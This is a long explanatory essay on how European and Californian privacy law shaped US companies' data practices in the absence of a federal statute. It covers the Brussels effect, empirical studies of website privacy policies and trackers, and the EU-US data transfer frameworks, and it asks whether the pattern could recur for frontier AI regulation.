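# European and Californian privacy law in place of a US federal statute, and whether the pattern can recur for frontier AI

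## The missing US privacy statute and how outside laws reach American companies

The United States has no general law on what companies may do with personal data. Congress has passed laws for particular industries and kinds of information, and has left the rest to the states, private contracts and a consumer protection agency. By contrast, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost all personal data in almost every industry, and California passed a broad privacy law in 2018. That year Wilbur Ross, then US Secretary of Commerce, complained that American companies had already spent billions of dollars complying with the European rules. In *Global Data Privacy*, the Berkeley law professor Paul Schwartz (2019) interprets this remark as an admission of the rules' importance.

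Some parts of the usual account of how outside law filled the gap are much better supported than others. In this account, Europe and California wrote the rules, companies found it simplest to follow them everywhere, and Americans in other states benefited while Congress did nothing.

People now cite this history in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of mostly American companies train. The EU and several US states have passed laws for those companies. No comparable federal statute exists, and politicians in Washington have tried to override the state laws. Privacy is the obvious precedent for asking whether outside law can govern frontier AI if the federal government does not, but it helps only if one knows what the outside laws changed for Americans and how.

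### What federal law covers

American lawyers call the federal approach "sectoral". The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the main statutes. HIPAA, the health privacy law, generally bars doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors from disclosing a patient's information without consent. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires banks and other financial institutions to notify customers and let them opt out before sharing their private information with outside firms. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs credit files, and the Communications Act covers the customer records of telephone, cable and satellite companies.

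Each of these laws covers a type of company or a type of record, so whether federal law protects a fact depends on who holds it. A heart rate is protected in a hospital chart but usually not in a fitness app. HIPAA covers less than many people assume. *Full of Holes*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, points out that it misses most health data that companies collect outside a patient's dealings with doctors and insurers. No federal sector law covers data brokers, which compile and sell information on people they have no relationship with, unless their files count as credit reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law* explained in 2019 that the Constitution's privacy protections bind the government but not private companies.

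Without a general privacy statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban does not mention privacy, but the FTC has used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises, secured data badly, or used data in ways that customers would not expect and that could hurt them, according to a lawyers' guide from Global Legal Post. Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) describes the result as privacy by contract, meaning that outside the regulated sectors a company may gather, use and share what it likes so long as it describes its practices accurately.

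The EU, by contrast, treats data protection as a fundamental right, and under the GDPR a company needs a legal ground, such as consent or the performance of a contract, before it handles personal data. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016 and began applying it on 25 May 2018. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is greater. In 2018 California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, the first comprehensive privacy law in any state. It lets residents see and delete the data businesses hold on them and stop its sale. In November 2020 the state's voters approved a second law, the California Privacy Rights Act, which strengthened the first and set up an agency to enforce it. At least 18 more states had passed comprehensive laws by August 2025.

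### Four routes from one jurisdiction to another

A rule made in Brussels or Sacramento can change a company's behavior in Ohio in four different ways, and people who talk about "European rules going global" tend not to distinguish them.

The simplest way for outside laws to reach American companies is to bind them directly. Governments may regulate conduct that takes place in their territory or affects it, so the EU can bind a company in Seattle that serves customers in Lyon. This protects the customers in Lyon but, as Frankenreiter stresses, the GDPR does not apply to dealings between American businesses and American consumers. Enforcement is also harder against a company with no office or assets in the territory, because courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce a judgment that offends their own country's basic values. California has an advantage over Europe here because the US Constitution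 generally requires every other state to honor a California court's judgment.

A company may also apply the strict rule everywhere, even where no law requires it. Google and Facebook seemed to do this in the spring of 2018, when they announced changes to their data practices to comply with the GDPR and gave the new terms to users worldwide. Frankenreiter distinguishes companies that find it expensive to treat customers differently from those that expect higher standards to improve their reputation or attract customers who will pay for them. The two motives look the same from outside, but a company acting for its reputation can easily drop the higher standards once public opinion shifts. How many companies extended the GDPR's protections worldwide is disputed. In Frankenreiter's sample of 693 websites, most American services that changed their policies limited at least some of the new protections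 to Europeans.

The third way is for another government to copy the law. Schwartz cites a 2017 census by the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf, who found 120 countries with data privacy laws in the European style. Schwartz attributes this partly to the appeal of the ideas and partly to the EU's practice of writing one law for the public and private sectors together, which other countries can adopt with few changes. Unlike the voluntary adoption of a single standard, copying requires a legislature to act, and the US Congress has not passed such a law.

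Finally, a government can make access to its market, or to its people's data, conditional on commitments. EU law lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country once the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects the data adequately. Schwartz describes the power behind this as a data embargo. Japan applied for an adequacy decision based on its national privacy law. The United States had no general privacy law to put forward, so its officials negotiated arrangements under which individual companies volunteered to follow European-style standards. The FTC can enforce these promises through its power over deception, which gives a foreign standard some force in American law without an act of Congress.

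### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

The best-known theory of how this works comes from Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU can regulate global markets on its own, without treaties or the agreement of other governments. She calls it the de facto Brussels effect when companies extend EU rules to their business elsewhere, and the de jure Brussels effect when foreign governments adopt those rules. The first can lead to the second, because a company that has paid to meet the European standard has a reason to lobby at home for the same rule, so that local competitors must pay too. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) set out five conditions that must all hold for the effect to occur, and Bradford returned to them in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021).

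| Condition | What it requires | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies cannot afford to give up the market | An EU rule on recycling car parts moved Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had a strong presence in Europe, and barely touched American ones, which sold almost no cars there |
| Regulatory capacity | The jurisdiction has expert institutions that can punish violations | EU member states have kept corporate tax largely in their own hands, so the EU has little influence abroad on that subject |
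| Stringent standards | The jurisdiction prefers stricter rules than others do | On corporate governance the strictest rule after 2002 was widely thought to be American, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Inelastic targets | The thing under regulation cannot move away | Shoppers stay in Europe when the rules tighten, while a tax on financial trades could send the trading elsewhere |
| Nondivisibility | Companies cannot split their conduct by market, or gain too little from splitting it | Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a single strict authority can stop the whole deal |

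None of the five is unique to Europe. According to Bradford, the United States had the strictest consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted to them. In a 2020 column on Columbia Business School's website, she also argued that American inaction opened the way for the EU.

Bradford considers nondivisibility the most important condition in the theory because it explains why companies follow one rule worldwide in some fields and take advantage of lax countries in others. The merger case is an example of legal nondivisibility. She thinks technical nondivisibility often applies to data privacy, because the GDPR requires companies to build privacy into the design of their products, and a product tends to have one design. Frankenreiter doubts this because online services can now tell, with some certainty, where a user is and show that user a different version. If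 he is right, nondivisibility is weak for websites, however well the EU meets the other four conditions.

### The California car

The economic form of nondivisibility comes from differentiation cost, the cost to a company of treating customers in strict and lax places differently. Car emissions are the standard example. California has long required cleaner exhaust than other states. A carmaker can build two versions of each model, which means two sets of parts and a shorter production run for each, or it can build only the cleaner version and pay for the extra equipment even on cars sold in states that don't require it. If making two versions costs more than the extra equipment, the carmaker sells the cleaner version in every state.

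Whether a company follows an outside law for all its customers depends heavily on the kind of rule. Frankenreiter contrasts the design of a physical product, which is expensive to vary, with a mandatory warranty, which a company can easily limit to buyers in one place. Much of the argument over privacy is about whether a data protection rule is more like a rule on product design or a rule on warranties.

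The term "California effect" is usually traced to the political scientist David Vogel and his 1995 book *Trading Up*. According to Frankenreiter, Vogel described companies that sold in strict places lobbying for similar rules in lax ones, which tilted politics there toward more regulation. Laws spread this way by being copied, with help from business. Vogel did not claim, on Frankenreiter's reading, that carmakers built one car for all fifty states because of California. The early history fits the copying account, since the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) treats California's smog rules as the model for the national effort that produced the Environmental Protection Agency and the Clean Air Act around 1970.

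The market explanation also has some support. According to an article at Resilience, California received federal permission in 1973 to impose tough emissions standards from the 1975 model year. Because the state was the country's largest car market, manufacturers had strong reasons to change their models, and the catalytic converter is now standard equipment around the world. But this classic example of companies going beyond the law is weak evidence for the one-car theory, because many other governments have since passed emissions rules, which explain at least part of the converter's spread.

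### Floors and ceilings

California needed that go-ahead because the Clean Air Act otherwise bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law.

Federal statutes preempt state law in two main ways. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules, so states may set stricter ones. Most of the sector privacy laws work like this. Gramm-Leach-Bliley lets a bank share a customer's data unless the customer objects, but California and Vermont made financial institutions get the customer's agreement first. HIPAA likewise leaves "more stringent" state health privacy rules in place. Ceiling preemption displaces even stricter state rules. In a 1993 case, a widow claimed that the train that killed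 her husband had been going too fast. The Supreme Court held that state law could not require a lower speed than the maximum set by federal regulations.

Among the federal privacy statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to setting a ceiling on state rules. Congress amended it in 1996 to avoid a patchwork of conflicting state rules. But according to the Congressional Research Service, federal appeals courts have read its preemption clause narrowly, and one let Nevada make debt collectors wait sixty days before reporting a medical debt. Federal law can also displace more state law than its text suggests. The federal car safety statute expressly preserved liability under state common law, but the Supreme Court still rejected a claim against Honda over a missing airbag because it conflicted with the federal aim of letting carmakers choose among safety devices.

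Congress can also withdraw federal permission. It has overturned three of the waivers that let California set stricter vehicle rules, according to a copy of the emissions article at e-mc2.gr.

Congress could displace every state privacy law, or every state law on frontier AI, with a single statute. But it cannot repeal a European regulation, and an American company that does business in Europe remains subject to European law there whatever Congress decides. If Congress blocked stricter state AI rules and enacted few of its own, Americans would therefore have to rely on European law and on whatever share of its protections companies chose, or had promised, to extend to them.

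## The GDPR and what US websites gave their American users

European privacy law protects some Americans directly. Someone in Ohio who orders a book from a shop in Berlin has the GDPR's protection for that purchase. If they order from a shop in Cincinnati, the GDPR usually does not apply, and they have only the European-style rights the shop chose to offer. Most of the evidence on how many American companies chose to offer such rights dates from 2018, when the GDPR took effect and researchers could compare websites before and after.

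### Which visits the GDPR covers

Under Article 3, whether the GDPR applies to a website usually depends on where its operator is and where the user is. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) set out the four combinations of operator and user location in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*.

| | Website in the EU | Website outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| User in the EU | GDPR applies | GDPR applies if the site targets people in the EU or monitors their behavior there |
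| User outside the EU | GDPR applies | GDPR does not apply |

Whether the GDPR applies does not depend on the user's citizenship or home address. It covers an American who shops on a French website from a hotel in Paris, but not a French citizen in Ohio who uses an Ohio company's website.

A company headquartered elsewhere counts as being in the EU if it has a branch or subsidiary there and uses personal data in connection with that unit's work. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to Google because of the commercial and advertising activities of its French subsidiary.

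The GDPR greatly extended the reach of EU privacy law over foreign websites. Under the 1995 directive that preceded it, a company outside Europe came under European privacy law only if it used equipment there. The GDPR also covers a company that deliberately offers goods or services to people in the EU, or tracks what they do there. To judge whether an offer is deliberate, regulators look at factors such as the site's language, the currency it accepts and its marketing. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, gives the example of a Canadian online shop that ships to Europe. The shop must follow the regulation for its European customers, but not for its Canadian ones.

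It can be hard to tell which of the table's two bottom cells a case belongs in. Suppose an American company has a subsidiary in Dublin and handles an American customer's data in California. Frankenreiter thinks the Court of Justice is unlikely to apply the GDPR when the customer, the headquarters and the business units involved are all outside Europe, and notes that in the Google case the court was reluctant to extend European rights to mostly foreign situations. But there were few judgments in the spring of 2018, so companies had to guess whether the GDPR applied. From outside, a company that gave Americans European rights out of legal caution looks the same as one that did so to save money, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

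The GDPR also raised the fines for guessing wrong. The maximum fine for a privacy violation had ranged from 12,000 to 600,000 euros depending on the country. For large companies, the new maximum is 4 percent of worldwide revenue, including revenue from customers the regulation does not protect. The maximum for lesser violations is half that. Johnson writes that foreign companies that serve Europeans sometimes comply better than European companies do, and suggests that fines on global revenue may be the reason.

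Regulators have imposed the largest fines on only a few companies. By September 2022 a public tracker listed 1,279 fines worth about 2 billion euros. Most were for 10,000 euros or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. The record at the time of Johnson's review was the 1.2 billion euros that Meta was fined in May 2023 for handling Europeans' data in the United States. Unlike the biggest platforms, an ordinary American website had little reason to expect a ruinous fine.

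### The announcements of 2018

On 17 April 2018 Facebook announced new privacy protections "to everyone, no matter where you live". Google described its preparations for the GDPR on 11 May. Both companies had already been showing Americans and Europeans essentially the same privacy policy, and they continued to do so. By July more than three quarters of the text in each company's policy was new, and each policy had grown by more than 1,500 words. Microsoft announced in May that it would extend the GDPR's individual rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete one's data, to its consumer customers worldwide.

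These announcements persuaded many people that European law now governed the American internet. Frankenreiter counts four of the five biggest online service providers among the companies that chose to comply globally. But Americans received less than the announcements suggested, and other well-known companies did something different.

Facebook's facial recognition is the clearest case of a service that didn't match its announcement. The company said it would use the technology only for people who turned it on. Users in Europe did have to turn it on, but Facebook had already turned it on for many Americans. European law did not help those Americans, but the US government did when it included the episode in the complaint that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

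Facebook also reduced the number of people it legally owed European rights. Before the GDPR took effect, it replaced its European subsidiary with an American company as the provider of its service in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Users there moved from the bottom left cell of the table to the bottom right. Some commentators thought the main purpose was to prevent enforcement on those users' behalf.

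The timing of Facebook's announcement is another reason for caution about its motive. It came one month after newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. In ProMarket, an online publication, Frankenreiter asked whether Facebook was trying to calm its users and American regulators rather than to avoid the expense of running two systems.

On 22 May 2018 Amazon changed the privacy policies on its European sites but not on its American one. The new European text suggests that Amazon stopped tracking emails there. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had a new text on GDPR rights on its German site by late April, but its American policy stayed the same from August 2016 until January 2020. Facebook therefore gave Americans the new European text on one of its services but not on WhatsApp.

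Pinterest took a third approach. It showed everyone the same policy, which listed rights to see, correct, delete and move one's data but gave them only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). American users could read about these rights but did not have them.

Airbnb's US privacy policy of April 2018 told all users that they could have their personal information erased. In January 2019 Airbnb reworded the passage to say that people could request complete deletion "in certain jurisdictions". No law stopped it from withdrawing the earlier promise.

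### What 150 American sites promised

These examples conflict, so the number of companies of each type matters. Frankenreiter's 693 sites were 357 of the most visited websites in the United States, run by companies outside the EU, and 336 popular German and British sites for comparison. He collected copies of their privacy policies over two years from November 2017, as often as weekly, and made sure the American texts were those visitors in the United States would see.

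In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, US sites added text amounting to almost 20 percent of their privacy policies on average, far more than at any other time in the period. Half the US sites rewrote at least a tenth of their policies between April and July, compared with only 20 of the 357 in the three months from November to February. But 133 others added nothing, and only 66 changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook did.

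A company can reword its privacy policy without changing its users' rights, as Pinterest did for Americans. To measure the rights themselves, Frankenreiter used a hand-coded random sample of 150 US and 96 European sites. The sample included each site's policy from 2 April and 1 October 2018. The coders looked for nine things the GDPR requires. Seven were rights, such as the right to have one's data erased, and two concerned the company's legal grounds for collecting data. For each item, they recorded whether the company met the requirement for everyone, only for Europeans, or not at all. Each US site therefore has one score for its promises to Americans and another for its promises to Europeans.

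| Policies on 1 October 2018 | Average score out of nine | Sites meeting more than half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites, promises to Europeans | 6.13 | 73 |
| 150 US sites, promises to Europeans | 2.98 | 52 |
| 150 US sites, promises to Americans | 1.23 | 10 |

Of the 150 US sites, 44 promised Americans more in October than in April, and 10 promised them less. But five times as many sites offered most of the GDPR package to Europeans as offered it to Americans.

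Most of the American sites that treated Europeans and Americans alike promised neither group much. Of the 150 sites, 58 gave Europeans better terms and 92 promised both groups the same. Only 10 sites promised Americans more than half the items, so at least 82 of those 92 promised both groups half or less.

A comparison within companies supports the same conclusion. For 67 services, Frankenreiter compared the privacy policy on the American site with the one on the same operator's European site. The European policies gained an average of 13.7 percentage points more new text. The gap was at least five points for 33 of the 67, even though these companies knew about the GDPR and had already paid to write a new policy.

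### Did separate treatment cost too much?

The usual explanation for the 2018 rollouts is differentiation cost, the expense of treating users differently by location. If it is right, a site with many European visitors should be more likely to give everyone European rights, because it has less to gain from a laxer system for the rest. A small site should also be more likely to do so, because separating users requires some fixed spending, such as building a system that records where each person's data came from, and a large company can spread that spending over more users.

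Frankenreiter tested both predictions on the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. The share of European visitors made no statistically reliable difference. Larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same improved terms, which is the opposite of what the cost theory predicts. In his model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits and a tenth of its visitors in the EU has about a 24 percent chance of doing so, compared with about 40 percent for a similar shop with 113 million visits. A dating or adult site with 22 million visits has about an 81 percent chance.

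He thinks demand explains the dating sites' choice, since their customers have obvious reasons to care who sees their data. Demand may also explain the big platforms' choice, if people worry more about powerful companies, or the platforms may have hoped to convince American officials that no new law was necessary. In either case, the company chose the higher standard because doing so benefits it at home, and the EU supplied a standard with a recognizable name.

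This is good evidence that companies can easily limit written rights to one group of users, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the GDPR. Seventy sites is a small sample, and a right to deletion is among the easiest requirements to limit by country, since a company only has to check where the request comes from. Frankenreiter expects changes to a site's structure to be harder to confine to Europe. Bradford's claim that a digital product tends to have one design could therefore hold for the software even if it fails for the rights listed on the site.

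His count also gives every site equal weight. If four of the five largest providers adopted one policy worldwide, the share of Americans' time online that came under a GDPR-style policy was much larger than 10 in 150. How much that matters depends on whether those companies keep their promises and for how long. Companies that can cheaply separate American users from European ones can also cheaply withdraw the better terms.

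### Why another study found one policy for everyone

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached an apparently opposite result in *Filling the Void*. They hand-coded privacy policies from the US-facing and EU-facing websites of 177 firms and found that 75 percent used the same policy for both. They concluded that this pattern was consistent with firms avoiding the cost of treating US and EU users differently. They found no support for the explanation that firms extended GDPR terms because they feared sanctions if a policy written for Americans ended up applying to Europeans.

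Much of the conflict disappears because the 75 percent is the share of firms that used the same text, and one text can contain two sets of rights. Pinterest's single policy, for example, includes rights for Europeans only. Frankenreiter's coders recorded such clauses separately, and the 58 sites that favored Europeans include companies that showed everyone identical pages. How far the two studies still disagree depends on whether Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's coding of individual terms separates those clauses in the same way.

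A site can make the same promises to Americans and Europeans while promising little to either. By Frankenreiter's scores, 92 of his 150 US sites, or 61 percent, made the same promises to both groups, which is not far from 75 percent, yet the average score for Americans was 1.23 out of nine. The samples also differ. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with a website facing each market, while Frankenreiter studied the most popular sites in the United States, some of which had little European business and no reason to think about the GDPR.

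In NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview about the study, Davis said that many US privacy policies still do not reflect compliance with the GDPR, and that compliance is imperfect even in Europe. According to the interview, firms were more likely to give Americans the protections that were cheap to honor than the expensive ones. This fits a cost explanation, though the relevant cost is that of providing the protection, not of keeping separate systems for Europe and the US.

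Their most original finding is that a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of GDPR terms in a firm's American policy. They suggest that lawyers and compliance staff in the European office pass the standard on to their American colleagues. Marotta-Wurgler said that complying becomes a bigger deal when your colleagues in Europe tell you it is one. Two other explanations also fit. A firm with an EU office has already paid for the training and systems, so extending them costs less. Having such an office can also bring a company's handling of non-Europeans' data under the GDPR through Article 3, so some of these firms may have been doing what they believed the law required.

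Frankenreiter's figures are the better guide to what websites promised Americans, because he scored those promises separately. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis have the better evidence on which companies extend European terms to Americans. A company with European staff is more likely to do so than one that only sells to Europeans over the internet.

### Behind the privacy policy

All of this evidence concerns what companies promise in their privacy policies, which researchers read because outsiders mostly cannot see what companies do with personal data internally. Frankenreiter defends the method by arguing that a company that treats people worse than its policy promises risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. All the privacy professionals he interviewed dismissed the idea that companies quietly give Americans the rights that their policies reserve for Europeans.

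Facebook's facial recognition settings show that companies sometimes break their promises. Companies can also improve their practices without changing their policies. The GDPR requires companies to audit how they use data, and many must appoint a data protection officer. An American company that did these things may have become more careful with everyone's data. Outsiders can record some changes in practice, and the picture from those records is more complicated than the one from the policies.

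When a browser opens a web page, it usually also loads material from other companies' servers, such as an advertisement, a video player or a tool that counts visitors. Each request reveals the visitor's internet address to the outside company, which may send back a cookie, a small file that lets it recognize the same device later. The GDPR gave websites a reason to use fewer outside companies, because a site must tell its users about any transfer of their personal data to such a company and may share liability for what the company does with it.

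Peukert and colleagues counted these requests on 110,706 websites, using a public archive that loads home pages about twice a month. Their data run from May 2017 to November 2018, a year before the GDPR and six months after. The average site contacted 15.6 outside domains, and 6.7 of them set cookies. Because the numbers had been rising for years, a simple comparison of averages would mislead, so the researchers estimated the sudden change in May 2018 separately from the trend. In simplified form, their model for site *i* at time *t* is:

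log(D + 1) = site's usual level + trend + change in trend after May 2018 + δ × After + error

D is the number of outside domains the site contacts, and After is 1 once the GDPR applies and 0 before. The coefficient δ measures the immediate change. They estimated δ for each of the four cells in the territorial table.

| Website | Audience | Number of sites | Change in outside domains | Change in domains that set cookies |
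|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | 21,527 | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | 7,600 | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | 12,973 | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | 68,567 | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row, the one that bears on Americans, shows that sites with no legal duty under the GDPR contacted fewer outside domains when it took effect, which is consistent with a de facto Brussels effect. But the cut was small and brief. These sites had been contacting about 15 outside domains each, so a fall of 2.2 percent is equivalent to one site in three dropping a single domain. By mid-November 2018 they were contacting considerably more outside domains than just before the GDPR took effect.

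The number of domains setting cookies followed a slightly different course. In the three groups that the GDPR covered, it stopped growing and stayed lower. Among sites outside the law's reach, it had returned to its old level by October. The number then fell again in all four groups. Apple had released a version of Safari in September that blocked cookies used to track people from site to site, and Firefox followed in late October. Peukert and colleagues offer these browser changes only as a possible cause. If they are right, two browser makers reduced the number of cookie-setting domains even on sites where the GDPR's effect had lasted only a few months.

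Even the small fall is hard to interpret. The GDPR affected websites everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and the researchers do not claim firm proof that it caused the fall. They did check whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal could explain the result, and found that requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. The 68,567 sites include those of Brazilian, Japanese and other non-European operators as well as American ones. Some operators may have cut back because they were unsure whether the GDPR applied to them. The fall came mostly from less popular sites and is hard to detect among the 599 sites in the world's top 1,000.

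That last finding seems to conflict with Frankenreiter's finding that larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, but the two concern different decisions. A small site can remove an advertising tool for all its visitors in an afternoon. A large platform that offers a worldwide right to deletion has to answer the requests, but it also gains publicity.

Asking companies for one's data tests their practice more directly. For *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (2021), Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues recruited people in Canada and the EU to request their data from 35 multinational airlines and social media companies around the time the GDPR was introduced. Compared with studies from 2013, companies had become better at answering Canadians, although Canada's federal privacy law had not changed. The researchers think the threat of enforcement was the main cause, because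 the GDPR's requirements closely resembled those of the 1995 directive but its penalties were far heavier.

The two sets of requests were made five years apart, and a company's attitude to privacy can change in that time for many reasons. The study is also limited as evidence about Americans, because Canadian law already gave Canada's residents a right to see their data. The companies were getting better at obeying a rule that already bound them. Most Americans in 2018 had no such general right, so a company would have had to grant them the right as well as honor it.

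### What the rules cost

Critics of the GDPR argue that it hurt businesses, small ones most of all, and some of the best evidence comes from the market for website tools. After May 2018, the number of sites using Google's tools fell by about 2.6 percent, but other vendors lost more, so Google's market share rose by about 0.27 percentage points from just under 30 percent. Peukert and colleagues also found that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares, rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 percent. When they left Google out, they found no measurable change.

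A quarter of a percentage point is a small gain. Earlier work by Johnson and co-authors found a 17 percent rise in concentration, but it followed only the top sites in each country over a shorter time, so the size of the effect depends on which sites are counted and when. Some increase is plausible either way, because a website that may be liable for its vendors' mistakes has a reason to prefer a vendor with a large legal department.

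In Johnson's review of the literature, most studies found harm to firms. The regulation added costs and lowered revenue. Investors put less money into technology ventures, especially those that relied most on data. Companies left the market faster, and fewer new ones entered. The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Researchers did not find the feared reductions in what websites published or in the connections between internet networks, and advertising revenue fell modestly. In one study that Peukert and colleagues cite, more customers agreed to marketing after the GDPR and sales rose.

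The Brussels effect makes some of these estimates less reliable. Economists often measure a law's impact by comparing the people or companies it covers with similar ones it does not. If American companies also changed their practices because of the GDPR, comparing them with European companies will miss whatever part of the effect the two share. Enforcement also varied by country and firm size, so studies of the period after 2018 describe a law that regulators applied unevenly.

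The usual reply to the critics is that these studies measure what is easy to measure. A company's lost revenue appears in its accounts, but nobody records a data file that was never compiled or a leak that did not happen. Johnson, who is not a strong supporter of the regulation, accepts that this difficulty largely explains the shortage of research on consumers. He reports that companies collected and used less data after the GDPR, which suggests a real improvement in privacy, and that surveys have put a value on people's data rights. However, one line of economic modeling suggests that consumers lost out because companies developed fewer new products. None of this work gives a total effect on consumers to compare with the losses to firms.

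For Americans, the balance also depends on why a company extended the rules to them. Frankenreiter imagines a manufacturer that sells plastic widgets in two neighboring countries. One country then requires steel, which is more expensive. If the manufacturer cannot afford to make both kinds, buyers in the other country must pay for steel widgets that they did not want and their legislature did not require. A company that adopts the stricter rule because it expects customers at home to value it imposes no such burden. His evidence suggests that most of the American sites that gave everyone European rights in 2018 did so for this second reason, which makes their decision easier to defend.

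## European limits on data transfers and the promises US companies made

Most American sites that gave everyone European rights in 2018 did so by choice and could easily withdraw them, as Airbnb later did. Companies that need personal data from Europe have less freedom. Since the late 1990s, EU law has let personal data leave the EU only under set conditions. These apply when a French hospital stores records with an American cloud service, or when a Dublin office sends payroll data to headquarters in Chicago. Without these conditions, a company could escape European privacy law by moving its files abroad.

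### What a lawful transfer requires

An adequacy decision is the simplest basis for a transfer. The EU's Court of Justice requires the approved country to provide protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, though its law does not have to copy the GDPR. Without such a decision, the sender and recipient usually sign standard contractual clauses, a European Commission template in which the recipient promises to respect GDPR rights. A multinational can also ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules for transfers among its own offices.

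European regulators can order a company to stop a transfer as well as fine it. In 2023 the Irish regulator imposed the record fine on Meta for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard contract clauses, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The regulator objected that American intelligence agencies could obtain the data. Meta could not solve this by rewriting its contracts, because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency.

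Only Washington could remove that objection, so Europe's leverage over companies became leverage over the US government. American officials openly cite trade as a reason to cooperate. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, quotes Alex Greenstein, who runs the current arrangement at the US Commerce Department. Greenstein valued the transatlantic economic relationship at $9.8 trillion and said that "a lot of that does depend on the ability to transfer data". That figure covers the whole relationship and is not an estimate of what a halt to transfers would cost.

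### How a promise to Europe became enforceable in America

The first arrangement for individual American companies was Safe Harbor, which the two governments agreed in 2000. Its successors, Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework, kept the same basic design:

1. An American company publishes a commitment to follow a list of principles drawn from European law. For example, it must tell people how it will use their data, give them a choice before using it for a different purpose, keep it secure and let them see it.
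2. The company certifies to the Commerce Department that it follows the principles, and renews the certification every year. The department puts it on a public list.
3. European companies may then send it personal data, because the Commission's adequacy decision covers the companies on the list and no other American company.
4. A person with a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute body. Binding arbitration is available if neither resolves it.
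5. If the company has broken its public commitment, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the breach as deception.

No American law requires a company to join a transfer framework, but a company that joins and then breaks its promises violates American law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

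In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built from Gmail users' contacts. Google had certified under Safe Harbor, so it had promised to give people notice and a choice before putting their data to a new use. In March 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had broken that promise. This was the agency's first case over the substance of the Safe Harbor principles. Until then it had pursued only companies that falsely claimed to be certified. Google settled and accepted a company-wide privacy program with outside audits for twenty years. The next year it paid $22.5 million for breaching the settlement order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

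Americans used Gmail and Safari too, so they benefited from a case that rested partly on a promise to Europe. It is less clear how much Safe Harbor contributed, because the FTC also accused Google of breaking its own privacy policy and could probably have obtained the same order on that ground. In 2022, the FTC brought a similar case against Twitter, which had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and used them to target advertising. The charges included a false claim of compliance with Privacy Shield, but the $150 million penalty was possible because Twitter had breached an earlier FTC order.

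Direct protection for Americans is narrower still. The principles apply to personal data that a company receives from Europe, and a certified company can treat its American customers' data differently. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organizations were taking part in the framework by November 2026. These organizations have made an enforceable promise about Europeans' data, but their number is little evidence of how they treat Americans' data.

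### Two defeats over surveillance

Company promises satisfied the Commission, which has approved three arrangements with the United States. The Court of Justice struck down the first two because of what the US government could do with the data.

| Arrangement | Commission approval | What the US government offered on surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 | Nothing specific, and national security needs could override the principles | Struck down in October 2015 (*Schrems I*) |
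| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Written assurances and an ombudsperson at the State Department | Struck down in July 2020 (*Schrems II*) |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | An executive order limiting surveillance and a new review court | Upheld by the EU's General Court in September 2025, with an appeal pending |

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student at the time, brought the first case after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about how American intelligence agencies got access to data held by internet companies. The Court of Justice noted that Safe Harbor bound the companies that joined it but not the American authorities. It also found that the Commission had never established whether US law limited the government's access or gave Europeans a remedy.

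Privacy Shield was meant to meet the Court's objections. Congress also passed the Judicial Redress Act in February 2016, which let citizens of designated foreign countries sue federal agencies over some misuses of their records. European pressure helped produce this American privacy statute, but it gave foreigners rights that Americans already had under a 1974 law. In 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield because American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. Standard contractual clauses remained valid, but companies that used them had to check whether surveillance in the recipient's country would prevent the recipient from honoring the contract.

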